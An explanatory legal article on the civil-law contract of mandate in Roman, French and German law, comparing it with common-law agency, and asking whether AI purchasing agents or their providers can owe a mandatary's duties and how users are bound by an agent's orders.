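# The civil-law contract of mandate and whether AI agents can act as mandataries

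## What is a contract of mandate, and what does a mandatary owe?

Mandate is a contract in which one person agrees to handle a matter for another. It belongs to the civil law, the family of legal systems that grew out of Roman law and now covers most of continental Europe, Latin America and places such as Quebec. For example, suppose Claire asks Marc, who knows about pianos, to buy her a second-hand one for up to 3,000 euros, and Marc agrees. Claire is the principal and Marc is the mandatary.

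The contract of mandate governs the relationship between Claire and Marc. It determines whether he has to go looking for a piano, how careful he must be, who pays if he spends too much, and whether he may sell her his own. Who owes the dealer the price Marc agrees to depends on representation, the mechanism by which one person's legal act takes effect directly for another, and on authority, the power to bind the principal in this way. Roman jurists had the contract of mandate without representation. The drafters of the French Civil Code of 1804 combined the two, and the drafters of the German code of 1900 separated them again.

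### The Roman contract

The Roman *mandatum* required only agreement, in any form. *The Contract of Mandatum and The Notion of Amicitia* (Deere, 1994) dates its recognition to before 123 BC, because in that year a praetor (the magistrate in charge of the courts) refused to allow an action on mandate against a dead mandatary's heirs, which implies that people could already sue living mandataries.

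A Roman mandate also had to be unpaid. The jurist Paul held that it was otherwise void, because mandate originates in duty and friendship, and that payment made the contract one of hire (Digest 17.1.1.4). Gaius, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook of the second century AD, applies the distinction even to clothes given to a fuller to clean or a tailor to mend. The contract is hire if the parties fix a fee, and mandate if the work is done for nothing. From the early third century, a mandatary could recover an honorarium agreed in advance, but only through a special procedure before a magistrate. Deere stresses that the mandatary could never recover it by the action on mandate itself.

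Gaius also excluded commissions that serve only the person who receives them. If I advise you to lend out your idle money and the borrower doesn't repay you, you can't sue me, because you should have used your own judgment. Following the earlier jurist Sabinus, he made an exception where I told you to lend to Titius in particular, because you wouldn't have lent him the money otherwise.

Roman mandate involved no direct representation. In Rome, Marc would have bought the piano in his own name, owed the seller the price himself and become the owner. He would then have had to transfer the piano to Claire, who would have had to repay him. Claire could sue for performance, transfer or damages, and Marc for his expenses. A mandatary who lost the principal's suit suffered *infamia*, a civil disgrace that barred him from holding office or appearing in court for others, and Cicero thought such a judgment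 as shameful as one for theft. Yet the mandatary could at best recover what he had spent, and he could not claim for losses that merely happened along the way, such as shipwreck or robbery. Kehoe (2020), in *Mandate and the Management of Business in the Roman Empire*, treats this imbalance as a problem of incentives and traces the arrangement to upper-class ideas of friendship and reciprocity, under which an unpaid mandatary would later ask for favours himself.

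Anyone could decline a mandate, but a mandatary who accepted had to perform or withdraw early enough for the principal to make other arrangements. Scholars still dispute how careful he had to be. *Excess of Mandate and the Alleged Strictness of the Sabinians* (Kacprzak, 2017) reviews theories ranging from liability for fraud alone to liability for negligence as well, and the texts don't settle the matter. In one of them, Ulpian discusses a man commissioned to buy a slave who lets someone else buy the slave. The man is liable whether he stepped aside for a bribe or out of kindness to the other buyer. He has been disloyal in both cases, which shows that the jurists' attention was on loyalty. Kacprzak plausibly infers that a mandatary who was simply too slow would have owed nothing.

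The best-known problem in Roman mandate is what you can recover if I commission you to buy an estate for 100,000 sesterces and you pay 150,000. Two schools of jurists disagreed. The Sabinians, in the answer Gaius reports at 3.161, gave you no action, even if you were willing to hand over the estate for the 100,000 I had authorised, so you kept the land and bore the whole price. The Proculians let you hand over the estate and recover 100,000, so you lost only the extra 50,000. Nobody thought you could recover 150,000, but everyone agreed that you could recover your outlay if you bought for less, because an order to buy at 100,000 includes an order to buy more cheaply if possible. If the estate had been available at 100,000, I could also sue you for what your failure cost me.

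In another work, excerpted in the Digest, Gaius called the Proculian view the kinder one, and most modern scholars have agreed with him. They have looked for social reasons for the Sabinian answer, for instance that accepting land below cost would be an unwanted gift and so an insult. Kacprzak thinks the Sabinians had the better legal argument. Suppose nobody will sell the estate for less than 150,000. You no longer have to buy it for me, and you may buy it for yourself. Under the Proculian rule you then hold a one-way option. If the land turns out to be worth 200,000, you keep it, and I can't claim it even by offering the full price. If it has a hidden defect and is worth 60,000, you pass it to me for 100,000 and cut your loss from 90,000 to 50,000. Paul records the general objection that it is unfair for me to have no action against you if you are unwilling, while you have one against me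 if you are willing.

The Proculians could answer that I wanted the estate for 100,000 and am getting it for that, so a refusal looks like bad faith. Kacprzak's argument has force if the mandatary may make up his mind late, but much less if he must choose at once. German commercial law still contains a Proculian rule that requires this prompt choice. Under § 386 of the Commercial Code, a commission agent (a merchant who trades in his own name for someone else's account) who has paid more than the principal's limit can hold the principal to the purchase if he offers to cover the difference when he reports the deal.

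### French law: mandate with representation built in

Article 1984 of the French Civil Code defines mandate as an act by which one person gives another the power to do something for the principal and in the principal's name. The wording dates from the original 1804 edition, which Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces. The requirement to act in the principal's name departs from Roman law. Under the French rule, if Marc buys within his mandate and says he is buying for Claire, she becomes the dealer's debtor and he is not bound. The article refers only to "something", but French lawyers take this to mean a legal act, which excludes the tailor who works for free. The university course published by UNJF likewise defines mandate as the contract for concluding a legal act in another's name.

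The contract requires the mandatary's acceptance, which he can give by starting to perform (article 1985). It is unpaid unless the parties agree otherwise (article 1986), though courts presume that a professional's mandate is paid. A mandate may cover one affair or all of the principal's affairs (article 1987), but a mandate in general terms extends only to acts of administration; the mandatary needs an express mandate to sell or mortgage property (article 1988). He may do nothing beyond the terms of his mandate (article 1989). A minor can serve as mandatary, but the principal then has only the limited claims that the law allows against minors (article 1990), and so bears the risk of choosing one.

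Under article 1991, the mandatary must perform the mandate for as long as he holds it, and owes damages if he does not. If the principal dies, he must finish what he has begun if delay would be dangerous. Article 1992 makes him liable for fraud and for faults in management, but courts are to apply the liability for faults less strictly if he is unpaid. So if Marc fails to notice a cracked soundboard, a court should treat him more leniently if Claire was not paying him.

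A mandatary who appoints a substitute is liable for the substitute if he had no power to appoint one. He is also liable if he had the power to appoint a substitute of his choice and chose someone notoriously incompetent or insolvent. In every case, the principal can sue the substitute directly (article 1994). If there are several mandataries, each is liable only for himself unless the contract makes them jointly liable (article 1995).

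The principal also has duties. She must perform the commitments the mandatary made within the power she gave him, but those beyond it only if she ratifies them (article 1998). She must repay his advances and expenses and pay any promised fee. If he was not at fault, she must do so even if the business failed, and she can't reduce the repayment by arguing that he could have spent less (article 1999). She owes interest on his advances from the day he made them (article 2001). Under article 2000, which reverses the Roman rule about shipwreck and robbers, she must also compensate him for losses he suffered in the course of the business without any imprudence of his own.

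The principal may revoke the mandate at any time (article 2004), but if she notifies only the mandatary, the revocation does not affect third parties who dealt with him without knowing of it (article 2005). The mandatary may resign, but he must compensate the principal for any harm this causes her, unless continuing would have caused him considerable harm (article 2007). Death also ends the mandate (article 2003), though anything the mandatary does before he learns of the principal's death remains valid (article 2008).

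For two centuries these articles served as the general French law of representation because there were no others. The contract-law reform of February 2016 added separate rules on representation, articles 1153 to 1161, which apply whether the power comes from a contract, a statute or a court. The commentary *Gestion immobilière* concludes that they changed little, since with a few exceptions the drafters codified existing rules, taken largely from the old articles on mandate.

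A representative may act only within the powers he has received (article 1153). When he does so in the principal's name, the principal alone is liable on the contract, but if he contracts in his own name, he alone is liable, even if he has said he is acting for someone else (article 1154). An act without authority or beyond it has no effect against the principal unless the third party legitimately believed in the authority, in particular because of what the principal said or did (article 1156). French courts had developed this rule, known as apparent authority, long before the article was written. A third party who did not know that the representative lacked authority for the act can instead have the contract annulled, until the principal ratifies it.

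Article 1157 covers a representative who stays within his powers but uses them against the principal. The principal can have the act annulled if the third party knew of this or could not have failed to know. Under article 1158, a third party who is unsure of the extent of a contractual power may write to ask the principal. If the principal does not answer within a reasonable time, the law treats the representative as authorised.

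### German law: the contract and the authority come apart

The German Civil Code (BGB) keeps the Roman idea that mandate is unpaid. Under § 662, a person who accepts a mandate (*Auftrag*) undertakes to carry out a transaction for the principal without payment. Verrico (2024), in *Die deutsche Mandatarhaftung*, observes that only the Greek code, which follows the German model, also keeps gratuitousness as a defining feature. Although unpaid, the German mandatary is liable for intent and every degree of negligence under the general rule of § 276, just as someone who is paid would be.

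Judges have been reluctant to accept this. In a 1998 case before the Frankfurt appeal court, a man had taken another person's car to a workshop as a favour and was to bring it back after the inspection. The court accepted that this was a contract because the matter had economic weight, but it read in a tacit waiver of liability because only the owner benefited and the driver had no insurance against the risk. Critics reply that someone who has promised to look after another's interests contradicts himself when he pleads that he did it for free. A court can also find that there was no contract, as the Federal Court of Justice did in 2015 when it held that a grandmother who drove children to a sports tournament was doing the club a pure favour. According to Verrico, the test in such cases is whether important economic interests are visibly at stake and the other side relies on the promise,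 or whether the helper has a legal or economic interest of his own.

Most people who manage other people's affairs for a living need a different contract, the *Geschäftsbesorgungsvertrag* of § 675. This is a contract for services or for work in which one party manages another's affairs. In practice, that means an independent economic activity, such as a lawyer's or an asset manager's. Most of the rules on the unpaid mandate apply to this contract, including those on expenses, instructions, information and handing over proceeds. The principal's right to revoke at any time (§ 671) does not apply, so the rules on services or work determine how a paid contract ends.

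None of these provisions allows the mandatary to bind anybody. The German civil code deals with agency and authority separately, in the general part of Book 1 (§§ 164 to 181), while mandate is in Book 2. This separation owes much to an 1866 article by the jurist Paul Laband. Earlier writers had treated authority as the external side of mandate. Laband pointed to the *Prokura*, a commercial power of representation whose scope the German commercial code of 1861 fixed by statute. If a merchant forbade the holder of a Prokura to sign bills of exchange and the holder signed one anyway, the merchant was still liable on it. The holder therefore had authority to do what the contract forbade. A commission agent, by contrast, had a mandate to buy but no authority to bind the principal. Laband concluded that mandate and authority coincide only by accident.

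In the German code, authority arises from a one-sided declaration by the principal, either to the representative or to the third party (§ 167), and the representative need not accept it. Suppose Claire writes to the dealer that Marc may buy a piano for her, and privately tells Marc not to go above 3,000 euros. He agrees to 3,500. In Germany the contract is valid and she owes the dealer 3,500, because the authority had no ceiling, but she has a claim against Marc for breaking his instructions. In France the private limit also limits Marc's power, so the dealer would have to rely on apparent authority, and he probably could because of her letter. The outcomes are often the same, but only the French dealer has to prove that he legitimately believed Marc had authority.

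The separation is only partial. Authority normally lapses when the underlying relationship ends (§ 168), and German courts won't let a third party rely on authority if he knew the representative was abusing it, or if the abuse should have been obvious to him.

A declaration of intent (a statement meant to have legal effect, such as an offer) that a representative makes within his authority and in the principal's name takes effect directly for and against the principal (§ 164). The representative needs only limited capacity to contract, so a child can bind an adult, but only from the age of seven (§ 165). If it matters whether someone was mistaken or knew of a fact, the representative's state of mind generally counts, rather than the principal's (§ 166). A contract made without authority binds the principal only if she ratifies it (§ 177). If she refuses, the supposed representative must perform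 or pay damages, whichever the other party chooses. He owes only reliance losses if he did not know that he lacked authority, and nothing if the other party knew or should have known that he lacked it (§ 179).

### Loyalty

Neither code has an article headed "loyalty" for mandataries. The duty is spread over several narrower rules, most of which have Roman ancestors.

The mandatary must follow instructions, but the German rule is more flexible. Under § 665, he may depart from them if he can assume that the principal would approve if she knew the facts, but he must tell her first and wait for her decision unless delay is dangerous. For example, if Marc finds a far better piano for 3,200 euros, he should telephone the principal before buying it.

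The mandatary must also report to the principal. A French mandatary must account for his management (article 1993). A German one must give the principal necessary information without being asked, answer questions about the state of the business, and give an account at the end (§ 666). Without these reports, the principal could hardly enforce the mandatary's other duties, since she usually wasn't there when he acted.

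A mandatary must give the principal whatever he gains from the business. Roman mandataries had to hand over the crops from land they had bought for another, and even slaves they had unexpectedly acquired with it. Article 1993 covers everything the mandatary received under his authority, including sums that nobody owed to the principal. Under § 667, he must hand over everything he obtains from carrying out the mandate, and German courts apply this rule to secret commissions. If the dealer secretly pays Marc 200 euros for bringing him a customer, Marc must give the money to Claire. In both France and Germany, a mandatary who uses the principal's money for himself owes interest on it (article 1996; § 668).

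French law has long restricted self-dealing by barring mandataries from buying property they are instructed to sell (article 1596). Article 1161 added a general rule in 2016, which Parliament limited in 2018 to the representation of natural persons. Under this rule, a representative may not act for several parties to a contract if their interests conflict, or contract with the principal on his own account. The contract is void unless a statute allows it or the principal has authorised or ratified it. Under § 181 of the BGB, a representative likewise may not conclude a transaction between the principal and himself, or between the principal and another person he also represents, unless he has permission or is merely performing an existing obligation. The German test is a formal one based on who is on each side of the deal, and the fairness of the price is in principle irrelevant. Marc can't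 use his authority to sell Claire his own piano without her consent. § 181 doesn't prevent him from buying his brother's piano for her, and if he made a bad bargain to please his brother, she has to rely on the contract of mandate.

### Agency in the common law

English and American lawyers use the concept of agency for these relationships. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines it as the fiduciary relationship that arises when a principal shows assent that an agent shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must put the principal's interests before his own in everything within the relationship. Courts derive particular duties from this general duty of loyalty, whereas the civil codes list particular duties and leave the general one to be inferred. Agency requires consent but not a contract,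 so an unpaid agent owes fiduciary duties even if neither side has made an enforceable promise. Agency also covers both the relationship between principal and agent and the agent's power to bind the principal and third parties to each other, which makes it closer to the French code of 1804 than to the German one. The sharpest practical difference arises when the agent doesn't disclose that he is acting for a principal. If Marc buys the piano in his own name, with Claire's authority but without mentioning her, a common-law court will generally let Claire and the dealer sue each other on the contract. In France or Germany, the dealer's contract is with Marc alone.

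## Can an AI agent be a mandatary, and if not, who owes the duties?

Suppose Claire gives the job to an AI agent instead of Marc. She types that she wants a second-hand piano for up to 3,000 euros, and the software replies that it will start looking. It compares listings, exchanges messages with dealers and orders a piano in her name, much as Marc would have done. A mandatary also owes duties to the principal, and the fact that the software does the work doesn't settle whether it owes Claire any.

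### What a mandatary needs

Under article 1984, one person gives a power to another, so a mandatary has to be a person. In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, including a company. In *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a doctoral thesis on legal personality for AI, Hawighorst (2026) classes AI systems without hesitation as objects under current law. People can make contracts about AI systems, but the systems can't be parties to a contract or a lawsuit.

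A mandatary also has to accept the mandate. In French law he can do so by starting to perform, but performance counts as acceptance only because it shows that somebody is willing to take on an obligation. When Marc rings the first dealer, Claire can infer that he has taken the job and will answer for it. She can't infer this when software replies to her or starts searching, because the software would owe her nothing if the search stopped halfway. At most she can infer from the reply that the software's provider is willing to do something for her, and then the provider is the candidate for mandatary.

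Finally, a mandatary who breaches his duties owes damages, which he pays out of his patrimony, the civil-law term for all of a person's assets and debts. He needn't be rich. Article 1994 makes a mandatary liable for choosing a notoriously insolvent substitute, which implies that insolvent people are sometimes appointed. But he must be able to own property, so that a judgment against him can be collected if his finances improve. An AI agent owns nothing, even if it has a payment wallet. If the money in the wallet is Claire's, an order to compensate her from it would only give her back her own money.

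DiMatteo, Poncibò and Cannarsa's *AI as Agents* (2022), a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that applying agency law to AI agents creates more problems than it solves. It argues that an AI agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, it has no patrimony, and it can't make the declaration of intent that agency law requires. Lawmakers therefore seem to need to grant AI agents personality before agency law can apply to them.

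The software's lack of legal personality is enough to show that it can't be a mandatary. The further claim, that without personality it can't make declarations of intent, matters for whether Claire is bound to the dealer. Even if the software can't declare anything itself, the law might treat its messages to the dealer as Claire's own declarations, and she could then owe the price without having any mandatary.

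### Minors and slaves

Capacity to contract is missing from this list because French law doesn't require it of a mandatary. Article 1990 lets a minor be a mandatary. The 1804 version, which Criminocorpus prints beside its 1965 replacement, covered women and emancipated minors, and it restricted the principal's claims against minors and against wives who had accepted without their husbands' authorisation. The 1965 statute dropped women from the article and opened it to unemancipated minors. The rule makes sense because the mandatary's acts take effect for the principal. When a mandatary buys a piano for Claire, she is the buyer, so she needs the capacity to buy it.

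Article 1990 is hard to extend to software, which Claire can't sue at all. It lets her appoint a minor, whom she can hardly sue, but it still presupposes a defendant. A minor owns property and can defend a lawsuit through his parents. He also owes whatever the general rules leave in place. For example, when a court annuls his contract, he must give back the profit he made from it (article 1352-4).

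French law is also stricter about mandates for future protection, which appoint someone to take over a person's affairs if she loses her faculties. Article 480, as reproduced in French Business Law, requires the mandatary to be a natural person or an officially listed legal person, and to have civil capacity throughout the mandate.

Roman slaves are the harder comparison, because Roman law treated them as property. A slave could not own anything, bring a lawsuit or owe a debt that a court would enforce, yet slaves ran shops, captained ships and lent money. Whatever a slave acquired went to his master automatically. The praetor let creditors sue the master for the slave's debts, through a set of actions that Gaius describes in book four of his *Institutes*. A master who had ordered the transaction, or had put the slave in charge of the shop or ship, was liable for the whole debt. Otherwise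 he was liable only up to the *peculium*, the fund he left in the slave's hands, plus whatever had benefited his own estate.

Suppose the peculium is 10,000 sesterces, the slave buys stock for 12,000 without orders, and the accounts show that he owes his master 3,000. The master deducts the 3,000 first, so the seller gets 7,000 (assuming none of the stock has ended up with the master). The 3,000 is the nearest thing here to a duty owed by the slave to the master, but it was only an entry in the accounts, because a master could not sue his own slave.

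So a legal system can hold one person to deals made by something it doesn't recognise as a person, and can even cap the liability. This is a precedent for attributing an AI agent's deals to a person, but not for treating the agent as a mandatary, because there was no contract of mandate between master and slave. The master had ownership and the power to punish, and the slave might hope to buy his freedom out of the peculium. These worked as substitutes for legal duties because slaves were human beings. A user can switch her agent off, but that doesn't compensate her for any loss. An outsider who gave a slave a commission could sue on it, but he had to sue the master, which suggests that a user should seek a remedy from the provider.

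### Making the agent a person

A legislature could remove the obstacle by statute, as legislatures have done for companies. In a resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. This was the last of six options, after compulsory insurance and several kinds of compensation fund, and Parliament also said that for now responsibility must lie with a human.

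By October 2020 the European Parliament had moved away from the idea. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, called for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems. SCL's *Proposed EU rules for AI seek to boost innovation, ethical standards* reports that members specified in a resolution on intellectual property that AI should not have legal personality.

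The case for legal personality is fairly simple for mandate. A statute could declare certain agents to be persons, set out how they accept a mandate, register them and require a minimum fund for each. Claire would then have a named defendant and wouldn't need to work out whether the user's instructions, the model or another firm's software had caused her loss.

The main difficulty is that somebody has to pay into the fund. If Claire does, suing her agent only returns her own money. If the provider does, she could have sued the provider directly, and legal personality may leave her worse off by limiting her claim to what is in the fund. Compulsory insurance would give her a solvent payer without creating a new kind of legal person. It is also hard to decide what the person is when the same model can run in thousands of copies at once and the provider can replace it overnight. Damages deter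 a human mandatary because he would rather keep his money, but they would affect an AI agent's behaviour only if the firm or user that trains or configures it took them into account, so the incentive works on that firm or user anyway.

Hawighorst treats legal personality as something legislatures confer within constitutional limits, rather than a property an AI system has or lacks. She examines legal culture, moral values and practical usefulness as grounds for conferring it. She concludes that personality for AI is feasible in theory and could clarify some questions of contract and liability, but that it isn't currently necessary and would require extensive legislation. That seems right for mandate at least, provided the existing rules assign the mandatary's duties to somebody suitable.

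### A human mandatary who uses AI

If Marc accepts Claire's mandate and then lets an AI agent do the searching and buying, he still owes her every duty of a mandatary. The agent isn't his substitute under article 1994, because that article gives the principal a direct claim against the substitute, and Claire would have no one to claim against.

The difficult case is one where Marc has done nothing wrong himself. He chose a reputable AI agent, gave it clear instructions and checked on it at sensible intervals, but it still bought a piano that the advertisement plainly described as beyond repair. If Marc's nephew had made that mistake while helping him, German law would hold Marc liable. Under § 664, a mandatary is liable for his helpers according to § 278, the general rule that a debtor is as responsible for the fault of people he uses to perform his obligation as he is for his own. But §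 278 refers to "persons", so it may not cover an AI agent.

Hacker's *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018) proposed applying § 278 to AI agents by analogy. In his example, a cleaning company sends a robot to a customer's flat every week. A 500-euro vase sits on a table whose stand looks like the trunk and branches of a tree. The neural network that processes the robot's sensor data classifies the table as a tree standing further away, so the robot bumps into it and the vase breaks. Nobody could have foreseen this particular error.

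The company would be liable under § 278 if a human cleaner had knocked the table over, but if a well-maintained vacuum cleaner had exploded, most German lawyers would hold the company not liable and tell the customer to claim against the manufacturer. Hacker's robot is both staff and tool, so he asks which kind of risk caused the loss. Customers can expect the company to bear personnel risk, the risk that whoever does the work makes an unpredictable decision. The company can't fully control that risk, but it can usually control it better than the customer can, and the customer chose to contract with the company, not the manufacturer. The robot's lack of legal personality doesn't matter, because § 278 has never required a legal relationship between debtor and helper.

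How far the analogy goes depends on the robot's autonomy. Hacker applies it to fully autonomous agents, which work without supervision and respond to new situations in ways that nobody has programmed in detail. A household robot that navigates by fixed rules is automated and remains a tool. For weakly autonomous agents, which need constant human guidance, the law should look at whether the supervisor was careless. For agents in between, the analogy holds if human correction is possible but planned only at isolated points, but not if an accompanying human has to intervene in a substantial number of critical situations, as in a test phase. The analogy also does not apply when a fully autonomous robot explodes because of bad soldering, since the robot is then only a defective product.

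This makes the robot a possible helper, but § 278 also requires fault. Many German writers think the analogy fails here, because an AI agent carries out whatever action its trained function ranks highest and so can't be careless in the sense of having been able to do better. Hacker replies that the human ability to act otherwise is itself disputed, and that private law measures negligence by an objective standard in any case. He rejects liability without fault because he thinks introducing it is up to the legislature. As a substitute for fault, he asks whether the same act would have been careless if the debtor had done it personally.

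Under this test, the company pays for the vase, because careful people don't knock over clearly visible tables. It wouldn't pay if the robot tore a sheet of foil that looked exactly like a plastered stone wall, since a careful person would have been fooled too. Hacker concedes that the test gives companies little legal reason to use robots that can do better than people. He considered comparing each agent with technical standards for its type, but found no sufficiently precise standards in 2018 and thought such standards belong in claims against manufacturers.

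The proposal gives a sensible result in Marc's case. A careful buyer reads the advertisement, so Marc is liable for the broken piano, but he wouldn't be liable if a forged certificate would have deceived any careful buyer. The proposal is weaker, as Hacker concedes, where an AI can do better than a careful person, and this problem has become more serious as AI has improved. If Marc's agent could have exposed the forgery in seconds by checking the serial number against a public database, it seems odd to excuse him because a person wouldn't have thought of it.

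The proposal also isn't settled law. Some writers treat every failure of an AI system as product risk. In 1995 the Düsseldorf appeal court refused to hold a debtor liable for helpers who are incapable of fault, although Hacker believes most scholars disagree with that decision. In France, the question under article 1992 would be whether Marc committed a fault in his management by letting the software buy unchecked.

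### A provider that runs the agent

A provider meets every requirement that its software fails, since it is a person, can accept a mandate through its terms of service, and usually has assets. Acting through software doesn't disqualify it, because a company always has to act through something. The open question is whether the provider has undertaken to handle Claire's affair or only to supply her with a program.

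A firm that sells monthly subscriptions to a general-purpose agent seems to provide a software service, and it owes working software and whatever else the contract promises. A firm is hard to distinguish from Marc if it advertises that it will find and buy your piano, selects the dealers, charges per purchase and can stop an order before it goes out. Using an agent to do the buying doesn't change this, just as an asset manager is still an asset manager when an algorithm picks the shares. Article 12 of the French Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to classify a contract by its content, even if the firm's terms call the product a software service.

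Which contract the user has with the provider also depends on who concludes the purchase. Wagman (2026) reports in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that users still had to approve every purchase when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 to let its agents pay merchants. A user who approves the order concludes the purchase herself, which probably rules out a French mandate because the provider performs no legal act in her name. A German *Geschäftsbesorgungsvertrag* remains possible, since managing someone's affairs can consist of searching and negotiating. French courts have had little occasion to decide these questions. In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority, found that services automating purchases were not yet available in France (*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*).

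The classification matters most when sellers pay the provider. Suppose two dealers offer equivalent pianos for 2,700 and 2,900 euros. The more expensive dealer pays the provider 150 euros per sale, and the agent orders from that dealer. If the provider is a mandatary, it must hand the 150 euros to Claire, as Marc would have to, and it is liable for the 200 euros she overpaid if the commission influenced the choice. If the provider also acts for the dealer, the rules against representing both sides may apply too. If the provider only supplies software, it keeps the commission unless it promised neutrality or consumer law gives Claire a claim.

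A mandatary may keep a commission if the principal knows of it and agrees. The provider might also argue that the payment proves it was never working for Claire, and that it runs a marketplace open to both sides. That argument becomes less convincing the more the provider advertises the agent as working for its customers.

Wagman reports that OpenAI took no cut of Wallet transactions at launch. But she warns that fees, paid placement or advertising would create a conflict of interest that users can't see, and she calls for an enforceable duty of loyalty. The Autorité de la concurrence also sees a risk that partnerships or advertising will influence agents' answers. Civil law already provides part of what Wagman wants, but only for users whose provider counts as a mandatary or a paid manager of their affairs.

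Claire's position is worse if Marc is the mandatary and uses the same provider's agent without knowing about the commission. Marc received none of it, so he has nothing to hand over. Under Hacker's approach, he may owe her the 200 euros, because a careful buyer would have taken the cheaper piano. The 150 euros stay with the provider, which has no contract with her, only with Marc.

### A user on her own, and payment "mandates"

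Claire might instead download an open model and run it on her own computer. In that case, nobody has agreed to look after her interests, so nobody owes her loyalty or diligence as a mandatary. She may have a claim against whoever sold her defective software. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, points out that European product liability law now expressly covers software and AI systems, but this law compensates for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad bargain. If the agent picks the wrong piano, Claire mostly bears the loss, as she would if she had picked it herself.

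She may still have signed something called a mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by AI agents, uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to record what a user asked for and approved. Rida uses "digital mandate" similarly, for an electronic attestation in a European identity wallet that shows a merchant, for example, that one party may spend up to 100 euros on another's behalf. Banks have long used the word this way. A direct debit mandate allows a creditor to collect money from your account but doesn't oblige the creditor to look after your finances.

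These records document a permission. Under German law, they resemble a one-sided grant of authority. They lack the promise by another person to handle the affair that a contract of mandate requires. If software adds its signature, that shows which program took part and that nobody has altered the record since, but it doesn't add a person who owes any duties.

Wagman describes what can go wrong even when the record is perfect. A user asks for a family holiday within 5,000 dollars, and the agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel forty minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman wants mandates to state priorities and conditions as well, such as a ban on non-refundable bookings without the user's consent. That would help a user prove her instructions against a human mandatary or a provider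 that had agreed to follow them. If she runs the agent alone, no one else is bound by those instructions, and the merchant can use the same record to show that she allowed the purchase.

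## How do civil lawyers bind a user to what an AI agent agrees?

Suppose Claire, who runs a small business in her own name, tells her AI agent to buy up to 10 laptops at 800 euros each. The agent orders 100 in her name from a dealer, who accepts. She expected to pay at most 8,000 euros and receives a bill for 80,000.

A contract needs two matching declarations of intent, and Claire's is hard to locate. German lawyers traditionally look for three things behind a declaration: the person wants to act, knows that the act has legal significance, and wants the particular transaction. Claire wanted to start the agent and knew it would place binding orders. But she did not want 100 laptops, and when the order went out she did not know the number or the dealer.

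A user can be bound to a transaction even if she didn't want that particular one. Someone who writes 100 when she means 10 has still ordered 100, although § 119 of the German Civil Code (BGB) may let her avoid the contract for mistake. Whether the user knew she would be making contracts is a harder question. Müller (2023) points out in *Der Einsatz Digitaler Agenten im Rechtsverkehr* that a firm that starts a share-trading program can hardly deny knowing this, since the program does nothing else. But a user who gives an agent a broad task may not know whether it will buy anything.

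### The order as Claire's own declaration

German lawyers faced a simpler version of the problem with vending machines, before the civil code came into force. The jurist Biermann argued that whoever sets up the machine makes a standing offer to the public, so a finished declaration already exists for each bar of chocolate inside. This reasoning doesn't work for a computer that composes its messages from the details of each transaction. In the early 1980s, Köhler argued that such a computer only carries out logical operations laid down by its operator. Because the operator controls what the message contains and when it goes out, it is her own declaration. Later writers extended this to systems that send messages without anyone's knowledge, arguing that the operator's general intention when she set up the program is enough.

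The Federal Court of Justice started from the same idea in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012). In September 2009 a man booked return flights from Dresden to Larnaca for two people on an airline's website. He hadn't decided who would go with him, so he typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") into both name fields for the second passenger. The form warned that names had to match the passenger's identity document and could not be changed after booking. The airline's system still confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and collected 365.42 euros for the two tickets. When the man called with a name, the airline told him he would have to cancel and book again. He flew alone, then sued to recover the second fare and for compensation for denied boarding.

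The court held that there was no contract for the second passenger, although the two declarations matched on the surface because the confirmation repeated the words the man had typed. The person or company using a computer system makes and receives the declarations, not the system, and what the declarations mean depends on how a human addressee could understand them in good faith. The airline had to understand that the man wanted to name his companion later, but he couldn't take an automatic confirmation as agreement to something the form had expressly excluded. He recovered 182.71 euros but no compensation.

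This reasoning favours the laptop dealer. He may read the order as coming from Claire, and an order for 100 laptops at 800 euros is clear. His position would be weaker if the order form also showed her limit of 10, because a human reader would notice the contradiction. However, the airline's system processed bookings by fixed rules, so the court didn't have to consider software that chooses what to buy.

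Müller thinks the difference is decisive. The user of an agent sets parameters that let her predict a tendency but no particular order, and she uses the agent because she doesn't want to settle each order herself. In his view, a general will formed at the start can't replace the missing decision. This seems too strict for an order of eight laptops at 790 euros, which is the kind of purchase Claire asked for. German law also accepts declarations whose content is completed later. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a man who had auctioned a new Volkswagen on ricardo.de was bound by the winning bid of 26,350 marks, less than half the list price, because he had declared in advance that he accepted the highest bid. Müller's objection is much stronger for an order of 100 laptops, which lies outside anything Claire had decided in advance.

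One fallback is to bind the user even if she wasn't aware of making a declaration. In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice held that a declaration can bind someone who didn't realise she was making one, if she should have realised that others would understand it that way. Müller objects that this rule is meant for people who make a declaration by accident, whereas someone who uses an agent to make contracts does so on purpose. He also fears that users could keep the agent's good bargains and avoid the bad ones, because declarations made without awareness are generally open to avoidance.

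### Risk instead of will

Wiebe proposed a more radical solution, the "electronic declaration of intent". He treats a person's will as only one of several reasons for attributing a declaration to her. Another is that the declaration came from a source of risk she controls. Claire chose the agent, set its limits and could have required it to ask before spending more than 8,000 euros, while the dealer could do none of this. Making Claire bear the risk also gives her a reason to configure and supervise the agent properly.

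The economic argument is convincing, but it doesn't show what Claire owes. Some writers who attribute an agent's declarations to its user on the basis of risk hold her to the full contract, with no right to avoid it. Others let her avoid it for mistake if she compensates the dealer for the losses he suffered by relying on it. Wiebe, as Müller reads him, excludes avoidance and makes the user's liability for faulty declarations depend on fault. Wiebe also accepts that control is a poor reason for attributing behaviour that nobody could foresee, and relies on economic and organisational arguments in those cases.

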